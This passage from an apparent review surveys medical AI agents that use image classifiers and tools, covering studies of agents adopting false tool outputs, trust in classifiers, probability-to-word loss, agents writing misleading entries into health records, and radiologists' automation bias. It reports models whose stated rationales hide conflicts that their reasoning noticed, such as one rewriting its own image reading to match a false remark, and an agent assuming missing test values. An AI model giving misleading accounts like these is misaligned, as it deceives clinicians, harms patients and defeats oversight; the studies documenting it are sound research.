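The group also presented the same false content to six of the models as if it came from the user. The source made little difference for searches and summaries. For calculations, false results from the tool displaced 39% of correct answers, but the same results from the user displaced only 0.2%. The pattern in the radiology audit was the reverse. Here too, the presentations differed in more than the source, including whether the model had access to a tool. Together, the two studies do not support a general rule about whether agents believe people or tools more.

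Language models have trouble choosing between sources. Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* that 21 language models often preferred a corrupted clinical guideline to the original.

### Stated reasons and the missing conflict

In the radiology audit, the agent's stated reasons would rarely have alerted a clinician or an investigator to a commission error. Each answer came with a one-sentence rationale, and Roy and colleagues had a language model check whether it mentioned a disagreement with the false finding. When they grouped the commission errors by model and condition, only one of the 11 groups had any rationales that mentioned the conflict (two of 13).

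Most of the rationales for these wrong answers cited the image. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that there was "no flattening to suggest hyperinflation" of the lungs. After reading the radiologist's false remark, it reported "loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour" in the same image. Someone who saw only the second rationale would think Opus 5 had reached the radiologist's conclusion independently. A single language model assigned the labels, and no person validated them, but the contrast in this example is clear from the quotations alone.

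A model's reasoning can reveal conflicts that its final answer omits. Yang, Song and colleagues read the full reasoning of two Qwen models in cases where the models had adopted a false calculation. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of these cases and contained the correct value in 64% to 73%. Yet across all models, only about 4% of the final answers that adopted false search results or calculations included a warning to the user. The researchers could obtain only summaries of the reasoning for the GPT and Gemini models. The summaries for two small GPT models mentioned a conflict in less than 15% of such cases.

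A trace that holds only final rationales or summaries is therefore of limited use for finding these errors. A more reliable record would contain the agent's answers before and after the tool call. A program could compare the two and find every change of answer, whatever reasons the agent gave.

However, asking the agent to give its own answer first may affect its later answer. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave models the records of intensive-care patients as their condition changed. When an earlier assessment altered a model's estimate, it made the estimate worse more often than better. Raising the earlier risk figure from 10% to 90%, with the current evidence unchanged, moved the models' estimates by 26 percentage points. One way to avoid this is to get the first answer in a separate session and keep it out of the agent's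 working text.

### Tests with trained classifiers

A real classifier makes mistakes on particular cases, which may also be hard for the agent. The closest tests of how agents handle such mistakes come from outside medicine, and their results support different conclusions.

In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) found that an agent deferred almost completely to its classifier, a frozen neural network that sorts scientific papers into 40 subjects using each paper's place in a citation network. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the agent's answer matched the classifier's between 97.6% and 99.2% of the time, although the classifier was often wrong. The agent could also request a score meant to flag likely errors, but in 83% of cases it made a single call, read the label and stopped.

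Larger models did not defer less to the classifier. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed with it about 60% of the time, and one with 3 billion agreed 97% of the time. Two models from other families, Mistral and OLMo, agreed with it only 53% and 60% of the time, but they were right on just 32% and 36% of the papers, while the classifier alone was right on 49%. All of these models are small and old by current standards, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's frontier agents.

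Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested much newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found the opposite problem. Seven language models diagnosed faults in a simulated chemical plant from a written summary of its measurements, then received the diagnosis of a statistical classifier trained on other runs of the same plant. The language models alone were right 64.7% of the time and the classifier 83.3%. With the classifier's diagnosis, the models reached 77.4%, which was still less accurate than the classifier alone.

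In 295 cases, a model was wrong and the classifier was right, and the models corrected their answer in 155 of them (*g* = 0.53). In 99 cases, a model was right and the classifier was wrong, and the models lost the right answer in 15 of them (*d* = 0.15). The models could tell right outputs from wrong ones to some extent, but they overrode the classifier too often. If they had always copied it, they would have lost the 84 right answers they kept but gained the 140 they missed. For comparison, physicians who used a language model in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) had a *g* of 0.64 and a *d* of 0.35.

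Kim's task involves six possible faults rather than a yes-or-no question, and the models' errors overlapped slightly with the classifier's. Even so, the formula for independent errors predicts a final accuracy of 78.5%, about one point above the measured figure.

Part of the models' reluctance may come from the prompt, in which Kim told them that the classifier's diagnosis was not itself physical evidence. He had also chosen a classifier that made enough errors to study. But the shortfall remained when he explicitly asked the models to arbitrate between the two diagnoses, and when he used a different classifier. More reasoning effort did not clearly remove it either.

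An agent may lack the information it needs to know when to ignore the classifier. Wang and Vemuri tried to predict when their agent should do so, using the classifier's confidence and three other features available at the time of the decision. A perfect choice between the available methods would have raised accuracy from 48% to 66%, but their best predictor captured at most a third of that gain. An agent may have the same problem with a polyp classifier that returns only a label and a score.

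In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent's preferred answer before and after each of 15,782 calls to image tools that read text, find objects or outline shapes. About 12% of the calls turned a wrong answer into a right one, 10% did the reverse, and the rest made no immediate difference. In a smaller sample, wrong tool outputs overturned 43 of 309 correct answers (14%). This figure is rough because two rounds of automatic labelling disagreed on more than a third of the sample.

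The same group also gave the model a false report that a detector had not found an object plainly visible in the picture. The model's average probability that the object was visible fell to 14%, compared with 99% after a correct report. Instructing the model to distrust outputs that contradicted the image raised the figure only to 46%. In clinical use, a false negative like this can lead a doctor to leave an adenoma in place.

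The medical evidence with real tools consists mostly of individual examples. *RadAgents* (2025) describes a chest X-ray on which a tool wrongly reported that the windpipe was in the middle. A second model disagreed, and the agent looked up three similar cases and correctly concluded that the windpipe had shifted to the right. This example shows that a justified override is possible, but not how often one happens. *Meissa* (2026) reports that a medical agent recovered from 10 of 14 tool errors, but in the example it gives, a tool had crashed, which is easier to detect than a wrong label. *CXReasonAgent* (2026), which describes another chest X-ray system, states that the agent may pass on incorrect tool evidence and that nobody has established whether it can detect such errors.

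### Making the agent more selective

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to verify automated findings against the image. When Roy and colleagues repeated the falsified-tool test with this instruction, commission errors fell from 83.3% to 50.0% for Haiku 4.5, from 42.9% to 21.4% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.0% to zero for Sonnet 5, and stayed at 7.7% for Opus 5. With so few questions, none of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models' rationales still did not mention the conflict.

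Yang, Song and colleagues had enough data to measure how instructions to check search results affect both the adoption of false results and accuracy with correct ones. Telling six models to compare each result with their own knowledge cut the adoption of false results from 75% to 68%, but it also lowered accuracy with correct results from 94% to 91%. Telling them to verify conflicts with further tool calls cut adoption less, to 70%, and left accuracy unchanged. In the formula, the first instruction lowered *d* partly by lowering *g*.

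Most tool descriptions contain little information, but telling the agent how reliable a tool is had only a small effect in this study. The models adopted false search results 71.5% of the time when the label gave a reliability of 0.10, and 73.7% when it gave 0.95. If agents treat classifier scores in the same way, passing on the 0.62 in the invented case would do little to make the agent more careful.

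Training has produced mixed results. None of the standard methods that Yang, Song and colleagues tried reduced adoption by much without reducing accuracy elsewhere. The chest X-ray agent of Gan and colleagues, described earlier, outperformed its best single network, but its training covered only six particular networks.

A less ambitious option is for the agent to report the disagreement without resolving it. Suppose the agent in the invented case reads the image first and calls the polyp an adenoma, and that the agent is right 75% of the time and the classifier 90%, on adenomas and harmless polyps alike. If half of such polyps are adenomas and the errors are independent, the polyp still has a 25% chance of being an adenoma after the classifier labels it "hyperplastic". The classifier's label is the best single guess, but the risk is far above the American limit of one in ten. The doctor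 should therefore remove the polyp, and a note containing only the word "hyperplastic" would omit the reason.

Software could flag such cases by comparing the agent's first answer with the classifier's label, without relying on the agent to mention the conflict. With these figures, it would flag 300 of every 1,000 polyps, and the classifier's label would be correct for 225 of them. It would miss only 25 of the classifier's 100 errors.

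## From a class label to a treatment plan

A doctor needs more than a correct label. In the invented polyp case, the agent's note combines a class, a diagnosis and a management decision without distinguishing them. The class is "hyperplastic", one of two labels the network can give an image. The diagnosis is a conclusion about the patient, in this case that the polyp is harmless. The management decision is to leave the polyp in place and repeat the colonoscopy in ten years.

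The classifier's only input is the image. To reach a diagnosis, somebody must also consider how common adenomas are among similar patients and what is known about this patient. To decide on treatment, somebody must then weigh the harm to the patient from removing the polyp against the harm from leaving it. Two doctors can therefore agree on the diagnosis but choose different plans. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, observe that this happens even when both doctors have the same information, because their circumstances differ. They consider this the main reason researchers have studied management far less than diagnosis.

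### How common the disease is

The positive predictive value is the share of patients with a positive label who have the disease. In the Danish study of GI Genius, it was 107 of 153 for small polyps, or 70%. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence (the share of patients who have the disease):

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

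The table applies a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 to 1,000 patients in two clinics.

| | Half have the disease | A tenth have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 450 | 90 |
| False positives | 100 | 180 |
| Positive predictive value | 450/550 = 0.82 | 90/270 = 0.33 |
| False negatives | 50 | 10 |
| True negatives | 400 | 720 |
| Risk of disease after a negative label | 50/450 = 0.11 | 10/730 = 0.01 |

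Both clinics use the same classifier, but in the second, healthy patients outnumber sick ones nine to one. A fifth of the healthy patients get a false positive, and they outnumber all the true cases. An agent that receives only the word "positive" cannot determine whether the patient's chance of having the disease is 82% or 33%, so the hospital has to supply the prevalence. In practice, sensitivity and specificity often change as well, because a clinic that sees fewer sick patients may also see milder disease.

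A patient's history also changes the probability of an adenoma before the test. For this classifier, a negative label ("hyperplastic") multiplies the odds of an adenoma by 0.10/0.80, or 0.125. Suppose one patient has had several adenomas and starts with a 70% chance that a new polyp is an adenoma, while another starts at 20%. After a "hyperplastic" label, the chance is 23% for the first patient and 3% for the second.

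Developers do not always pass this information on. ChatCAD, the early chest X-ray system, did not receive the patient's main complaint because its developers had no data set that included it.

### The costs of acting

A probability becomes a decision only when somebody compares the consequences. Let *p* be the probability of disease, *B* the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and *C* the harm of treating one who doesn't, both measured against no treatment. The expected gain from treating is

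*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

Treatment is warranted when this is above zero, which happens when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If the benefit and the harm are equal, the threshold is 0.5. A positive label then justifies treatment in the first clinic, where the probability is 0.82, but not in the second, where it is 0.33. If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold falls to 0.2 and a positive label justifies treatment in both. The 10% threshold for advanced ovarian surgery, described earlier, implies a benefit nine times the harm.

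Treating a polyp means removing it. *B* is the benefit of removing an adenoma, and *C* is the harm of removing a harmless polyp: a few extra minutes, a laboratory fee and a small risk of bleeding. The American limit of one adenoma in ten also implies that *B* is nine times *C*. If half of small polyps are adenomas, a polyp that the classifier in the table labels "hyperplastic" still has an 11% risk of being an adenoma, and the doctor should remove it. If only a tenth are adenomas, the risk is about 1% and the doctor can leave it. The advice switches from leaving the polyp to removing it when adenomas make up 47% of small polyps. In the Danish table they made up 62.5%, so the risk after a "hyperplastic" label would be 17%.

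The agent in the invented case also had a score, which implies a 38% chance of an adenoma if it is well calibrated. Leaving the polyp would then make sense only if the harm of removing a harmless polyp (*C*) were more than 0.61 times the benefit of removing an adenoma (*B*). Whether that is plausible depends on the patient's age, health and medication, which are not in the image or the score. It is hard to defend for a healthy 55-year-old. It may be quite reasonable for a frail 88-year-old, who would probably die of something else before a 4 mm adenoma became dangerous, or for a patient whose blood-thinning drugs make bleeding more likely.

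The formula covers only two options, and real plans usually have more. The doctor could also take a closer look at the polyp, ask a colleague or bring the next colonoscopy forward. The formula also does not supply *B* and *C*, and reasonable clinicians disagree about their values. But any note that recommends leaving a polyp implies some ratio between them, even if nobody chose one.

### When a probability becomes a word

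These calculations need a number, and some systems discard it before the language model starts work. Liu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *MedChat*, describe one that drafts reports on glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, from photographs of the retina. It works as follows:

1. A classifier turns the photograph into a probability of glaucoma.
2. The software replaces the probability with one of four grades, which Liu and colleagues call "no glaucoma", "possible glaucoma", "likely glaucoma" and "glaucoma detected".
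3. A second network outlines the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the cup, a hollow at its centre that tends to grow as glaucoma advances. The software takes the square root of the cup's share of the disc's area. If the cup fills 3,600 of the disc's 10,000 pixels, this cup-to-disc ratio is 0.6.
4. The software writes the grade and the ratio as sentences about "Network A" and "Network B", and adds the clinician's notes if there are any.
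5. GPT-4.1 lists the specialists who would be relevant, such as an ophthalmologist and a pharmacist. A separate GPT-4.1 agent plays each role and writes its own section, always from the same text.
6. A "director" agent merges the sections into one report.

Liu and colleagues replace the probability with a phrase because clinical reports use such phrases and because they expect language models to reason better with them. This can discard information needed to choose a treatment. As a hypothetical example, suppose that "likely glaucoma" covers scores from 0.50 to 0.75 and that a treatment is warranted above 0.60. Patients with scores of 0.52 and 0.74 would get the same phrase, although only the second should have the treatment. A patient with a score of 0.76 would get a different phrase from the patient with 0.74, despite having almost the same risk.

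An agent that receives only a word also can't correct for prevalence. Suppose the scores are well calibrated for a clinic where half of the patients have glaucoma, and a screening programme then uses the same classifier on a population where one in twenty does. A score of 0.74 then corresponds to a probability of about 13%. An agent with the score and the prevalence could calculate this, but one that receives "likely glaucoma" will write about a disease the patient probably doesn't have.

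Doctors also disagree on what words such as "likely" mean. Primary Care Notebook's *use of terms* reports such wide variation among GPs and hospital specialists that most of these terms have little specific value. It suggests a range of 56% to 95% for "likely", so the odds of disease could be between about 1.3 to 1 and 19 to 1. In ChatCAD+, the word covered scores from 0.5 to 0.9. A number can also mislead if the classifier is poorly calibrated, but a hospital can measure and correct that.

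The agents do receive the cup-to-disc ratio as a number, but the software calculates it from areas, so a round cup and a tall, narrow one of the same area give the same ratio. Doctors often measure the vertical ratio instead.

MedChat's instructions also hide where the findings came from. They tell each specialist agent not to mention Network A or B, as the ChatCAD paper had already suggested, and they tell the director not to refer to its sources. Liu and colleagues sensibly included the second rule because a sentence such as "all agents agree on a CDR of 0.43" would suggest independent agreement, when every agent had copied the figure from the same text. But a report that combines several specialists' contributions without naming a source could give the same false impression. The software shows the probability on the user's screen, while the downloadable PDF, as the MedChat paper describes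 it, contains the outlined image, the report and the chat.

In the paper's one worked example, the final report describes advanced glaucoma in the left eye and recommends stronger treatment, possibly surgery. The pharmacist agent reviews the patient's drugs, which the two networks could not have detected. Much of the plan therefore depends on the clinician's note, and Liu and colleagues say the output becomes more generic without one. They have not formally tested accuracy, which they leave to future work, so the example mainly shows how the method works.

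### Advice based on a label alone

*DL3M* (Hasan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) did test the written advice, in a system that passes on even less information than MedChat. Its classifier sorts endoscopy images of the digestive tract into eight classes: three diseases or abnormal findings (polyps, ulcerative colitis and inflammation of the gullet), three normal landmarks and two showing the removal of polyps. Accuracy averaged 97.5% over five rounds of testing, with four above 99% and one at 90%. The test collection has the same number of images in each class, which no clinic would see, so this figure does not give the predictive value of a label in practice.

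The language model receives the label without a score. One prompt has the model imagine speaking to "a patient diagnosed with" whatever the classifier returned, and explain causes, symptoms, treatments, medicines and diet. That wording presents the class as a diagnosis without adding any information. The prompt contains no age, history or current medication, so the model would base its advice on the same input for any two patients with the same label. The class "polyps" doesn't even separate adenomas from hyperplastic polyps, a distinction the doctor in the invented case needed.

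Hasan and colleagues started with 32 language models and dropped the weaker ones in stages. The best five correctly answered 98% or 99% of multiple-choice questions about the labelled conditions. The researchers then had the last 11 models justify their answers, and scored the justifications by their similarity to explanations that medical experts had approved. None reached 0.80, the researchers' threshold for high agreement. GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 0.53, and only one other model passed 0.50.

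These low scores probably understate the models' medical knowledge. The similarity measures penalise correct explanations that are worded differently from the reference text, and the settings limited each answer to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is very little for three justifications. OpenAI's o3-mini was among the best at multiple choice, yet it scored zero on two of the three similarity measures, which looks more like missing output than bad reasoning. A more reliable result is that the explanations were worse when the classifier had mislabelled the image. As Hasan and colleagues point out, a model that relies entirely on the label cannot detect the mistake.

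### Adding the patient's details

Doctors have long used risk calculators to combine a patient's details into a probability or a score. The HEART score, for example, adds up points for a patient's history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) to estimate the risk of a serious cardiac event. In *AgentMD*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 read the abstracts of medical papers and turn the calculators they described into 2,164 small programs. Given a description of a patient, the agent searches this collection, picks a calculator from the ten closest matches, fills in the values, runs the program and summarises the result.

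On 350 multiple-choice questions about patients' risks, AgentMD answered 87.7% correctly, against 40.9% for GPT-4 without the calculators. It chose the right calculator for only 82.3% of the questions, so some of its correct answers came from the wrong calculator. The calculators were fairly reliable. Reviewers of 100 calculators judged the logic correct in 87.6% of cases, and results matched manual calculation in 91.6% of tests. The match rate was 84% in a smaller set that included patients close to a decision boundary, where an error is most likely to change the treatment.

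AgentMD did worse on real notes. Jin and colleagues ran 16 common calculators on 698 notes from an emergency department at Yale, and doctors reviewed the five patients whom AgentMD ranked at highest risk on each one. They judged 80.6% of these patients eligible for the calculator. Where the patient was at least partly eligible, they rated 52.3% of the calculations fully correct and 28.5% partly correct. The HEART score and a rule for neck injuries had the worst results, because AgentMD wrongly assumed values that were missing from the notes. If a note doesn't mention troponin and the agent assumes a normal result, the patient gets a lower score and may go home. The doctors would rarely have caught such a case, because they reviewed only patients with high scores.

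A calculator also has to suit the question. Jin and colleagues compared AgentMD with GPT-4 alone at predicting deaths in hospital, using 604 calculators whose patient groups included at least one death. Only 113 of them did better than GPT-4. Many of the 604 were designed to predict something else, so the result reflects the choice of tool more than the quality of the programs. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models would probably choose better.

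### Managing a disease over time

*Integrated image-based deep learning and language models for primary diabetes care* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that researchers tried on actual patients, although it was a fixed pipeline and not an agent. The system combined a network that grades diabetic damage to the retina with a version of the language model LLaMA further trained on 371,763 real recommendations for people with diabetes.

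DeepDR-LLM can connect its neural network to its language model in two ways. In the automated version, the language model receives the network's grades directly, along with the patient's clinical data. In the other, a doctor uses the network's output to make the diagnosis, and the language model receives the doctor's conclusion, so the doctor can correct a wrong label before it affects any advice.

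With the network's help, primary care doctors raised their average accuracy at identifying patients who needed a specialist from 81.0% to 92.3%. Half of the test eyes needed referral, and the predictive value of a referral would be lower where fewer patients need one. If sensitivity and specificity were both 92.3%, 92 of every 100 referrals would be justified in a group like the test set, but only 57 in a clinic where one patient in ten needed a specialist.

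Li and colleagues then tested the whole system at one centre in China, with 397 patients whose doctors worked unaided and 372 whose doctors also had its recommendations. Among patients who needed an eye specialist, 77.8% of the assisted group saw one within two weeks, compared with 58.4% of the unassisted group. All of these patients already had the diagnosis, so the difference arose after it. Patients with newly diagnosed diabetes in the assisted group also reported better diets and took their medicines more regularly.

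This is encouraging, but the researchers did not assign patients at random. The same doctors treated both groups, patients reported their own diet and exercise, and follow-up lasted only four weeks. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's eyesight or diabetes improved.

A 2026 review, *Large language models for primary care ophthalmic education*, presents DeepDR-LLM as a model for combining screening, patient education and long-term care. A later diabetes system, described in *CDTD-Agent* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), has no neural network for images. Instead, one language model fills the roles of an endocrinologist, a practitioner of traditional Chinese medicine and a health manager, using passages retrieved from textbooks, guidelines and past cases. Thirty experts rated its Western treatment advice 4.07 out of 5, compared with 1.37 to 1.60 for three general models, but all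 the ratings concern a single patient case.

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) has no separate classifier either. Palepu and colleagues built it from two agents based on Gemini, Google's language model. The first talks with the patient, keeps a summary of the case and a list of likely diagnoses, and calls the second to plan care. The planning agent searches 627 clinical guidelines, reads about six of them in full, writes four draft plans and merges them into one, with a citation for each recommendation.

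The group compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors in 100 invented cases, each with three visits by text chat. Actors played the patients, and specialists rated the plans without knowing who had written them. The specialists judged 88% of AMIE's plans and 74% of the doctors' plans appropriate after the first visit, but the gap was not significant at later visits. AMIE's treatment recommendations were precise enough in 90% to 94% of cases, compared with 67% to 70% for the doctors.

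These results cover only the later part of the path from a label to a plan. The case scripts supplied test results and imaging findings, so AMIE did not have to read a scan or deal with a classifier's mistakes. The scripts also came from the guidelines that AMIE searched, although the doctors had access to the same documents. In the *Nature* version of *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, published in June, Saab, Stutz and colleagues (2026) say that AMIE needs further research before real-world use. The same day, in *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health*, Schaekermann (2026) announced that Google had launched a nationwide study of AI in real-world virtual care.

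### False statements in the record

Some agents go beyond drafting a plan. MIRA, described in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026), orders tests, prescribes drugs and arranges admissions, so far only in a simulated health record. An agent that writes to a record can make an uncertain finding look like a fact, because other staff will rely on the entry without seeing how the agent reached it.

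In October 2026, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues used a simulation at the Charité hospital in Berlin to measure how often this happens (*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*). They gave six agents 91 versions of invented radiology cases. The agents had to record whether staff had passed on an urgent finding, prepare notes for a cancer meeting, or update the status of a follow-up examination. In just under half of the versions, one document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body.

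The researchers counted an error as serious if it could have had immediate consequences for the patient's care. Without additional checks, the share of episodes with at least one serious error ranged from 7.3% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) to 27.1% (GLM-5.3), with an average of 19.4%. Even where no document was misleading, the average was 14.9%. Automated checks lowered the overall average to 13.2%, but 17.4% of the cases with a misleading document still ended in a serious error.

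The most common fault, at 30% of the serious errors, was a statement that contradicted its source or was more certain than it. One example is "pulmonary embolism excluded", based on an older scan from another hospital. The agents had usually read the misleading document, and 58% of the false written statements in those cases cited it. A citation is therefore weak evidence that a statement is true, although it shows where the statement came from.

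All the cases were synthetic German texts, so the percentages do not estimate error rates in real hospitals. The researchers also drafted the scenarios with help from a Claude model, which may have favoured the Claude agent. None of the agents used an image classifier, but a classifier's label could be mistaken for a certainty in the same way. In the invented case, the entry might read "4 mm hyperplastic polyp, left in place". Without the score or a note that no pathologist had examined the polyp, the next doctor would probably take this for an established diagnosis.

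## What the clinician's approval adds

In the invented case, a doctor read and approved the agent's note, but the mistake still affected the patient. How much the approval added depends on what the doctor did before giving it.

### Signatures and judgements

The final clinical judgement is the decision on diagnosis or care that somebody acts on for a particular patient, while a signature only records who approved an entry. The two usually go together, but in colonoscopy they can happen hours apart. A doctor decides to leave a polyp in place while withdrawing the instrument, perhaps at ten in the morning. If the same doctor signs the agent's note at half past five, along with the day's other notes, the signature comes too late to affect that decision. The signed note would also be the same whether the doctor had studied the polyp's surface and decided that it was harmless or had seen the word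 "hyperplastic" on the screen and moved on.

*Augmentation or erosion* similarly argues that a clinician can satisfy rules requiring human oversight by countersigning a recommendation without examining it.

### Four conditions

An approval can reasonably count as the clinician's own judgement only if the clinician:

1. has the evidence behind the recommendation,
2. is able to assess it,
3. has time to do so, and
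4. can refuse without a penalty.

Small changes to the polyp case make each of these fail in turn.

Suppose the screen shows only "hyperplastic" and the advice to leave the polyp. The doctor can see the polyp but not the score of 0.62, the threshold or the classifier's past accuracy. A doctor who knew that this classifier was wrong about one time in four when it labelled a polyp harmless, as GI Genius was in Denmark, would probably remove the polyp, but the label alone gives no reason to.

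Even if the screen shows all of this, a trainee who can't yet tell the two kinds of polyp apart by sight has no opinion of their own to compare with the label. Experienced doctors might also lose some of their skill. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists whose centres introduced software that detects polyps. In colonoscopies done without the software, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. The comparison was not randomised, so something else may explain the fall, and the study concerned finding polyps, not classifying them.

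A strict version of this condition would rule out much of ordinary medicine. Doctors accept pathologists' reports without being able to read the slides, but they know roughly how reliable such reports are, and they can call the pathologist if a result doesn't fit the patient. It seems enough that the clinician can assess either the finding or the reliability of its source. For a classifier, the hospital has to supply the information about reliability, because nobody can work out an error rate from one patient. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the company Epic that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Researchers who tested it on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. The doctors who saw its alerts one patient at a time had not recognised this.

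In another version, the doctor is experienced and the screen is complete, but six patients are waiting and the note is ready to sign. The doctor approves it after three seconds. Hospitals often buy such software to save time, and careful checking uses up some of the time saved. If checking the label takes as long as classifying the polyp unaided, the software saves no time at this step.

In the last version, the doctor has the evidence, the skill and the time, and suspects an adenoma. But approving the note takes one click, while rejecting it requires a written justification, and the hospital counts every hyperplastic polyp its doctors remove as waste. The doctor approves the note despite this suspicion, so the record contains a different judgement from the one the doctor formed.

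When all four conditions hold, the clinician has an opportunity to judge. Experiments with radiologists suggest that many do not use it well.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a category to show with each image and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

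| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiologists' society that published the study, reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job. These radiologists had the image in front of them and the skill to read it, and nothing in the described design penalised disagreement. They still chose the right category less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The four conditions therefore don't appear to be sufficient, though they may be necessary.

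Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones but did not measure how the radiologists would have done without any suggestion. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult regardless of the suggestion.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they assessed the same images with commercial software that marks suspicious regions. On the 14 cancers that the software failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 healthy cases where it marked something, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the false marks did not increase false alarms.

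Both changes would follow if the readers had simply become less willing to call anything suspicious when the software was on. They also looked around slightly less on the unmarked cancers (0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47), but that difference seems too small to explain the loss of sensitivity. The size of the effect is uncertain because the set contained far more software errors than a clinic would see and every reader did the unaided round first.

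The unmarked cancers are the closer comparison for the polyp case, because "hyperplastic" suggests that there is nothing more to look for, whereas a false mark gives the doctor something to inspect and dismiss. Inspection also takes time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reading in the same study took 25 seconds with no marks on the image and 34 seconds with four or more.

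Dratsch suggested safeguards in the press release, such as displaying the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but the experiment did not compare any of these. Training alone may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a trial in which all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and those who received wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. The review also cites an experiment in which wrong advice did about as much harm whether researchers attributed it to a human expert or to AI, so a second human opinion would not automatically avoid the problem.

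### The Swedish screening trial

A much larger study found that radiologists did better with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software first sorted the mammograms by risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist then read those at low or intermediate risk and two read those at high risk. Radiologists also used the software to help detect cancers.

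| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which *Augmentation or erosion* summarises. With AI, sensitivity is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the improvement comes from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women found at screening. The number diagnosed between screenings fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, which was not statistically significant. If some of the extra cancers would never have caused illness, part of the gain in sensitivity has no value to patients. The trial measured neither the number of such cancers nor deaths from breast cancer. The radiologists still found more cancers without more false alarms, and their reading workload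 fell by 44%.

These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues, mainly because the two studies measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues isolated the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The Swedish trial measured the whole programme, in which wrong outputs were mixed with a much larger number of helpful ones. If *e* is the share of suggestions that are wrong, a reader's overall accuracy is

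(1 − *e*) × accuracy after right suggestions + *e* × accuracy after wrong suggestions

With the inexperienced radiologists' figures and *e* = 0.30, as in the main part of the experiment, this gives about 62%, less than the 70% they would have scored by copying every suggestion. With *e* = 0.05, it gives 77%. The radiologists would be just as easily misled in both cases, but that would be hard to tell from the overall figure. The Swedish radiologists may likewise have missed more of the cancers that the software missed, while finding many others with its help.

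*Augmentation or erosion* proposes that AI helps clinicians most when it points to a place they can quickly inspect, and less when it supplies a conclusion. This fits a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, in which software that marks possible polyps raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, but nobody has tested the explanation directly. If it is right, a label such as "hyperplastic" is among the less helpful outputs, because the clinician can check it only by classifying the polyp again or sending it to a pathologist.

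A radiologist read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, either with AI or without it. The results favour reading with AI, but they can't show what the radiologists' final decisions contributed, because the software didn't decide alone in any group.

### Consulting the model before or after

Many experts advise clinicians to form their own opinion before they look at the machine's. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, says this is the easiest available protection against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees (Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*).

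In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if physicians see a model's analysis before or after giving their own answers. Seventy American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise both. Twenty-seven physicians saw the model's analysis first. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed, then saw the model's analysis and could revise their answers.

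| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after revision | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the model's analysis first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

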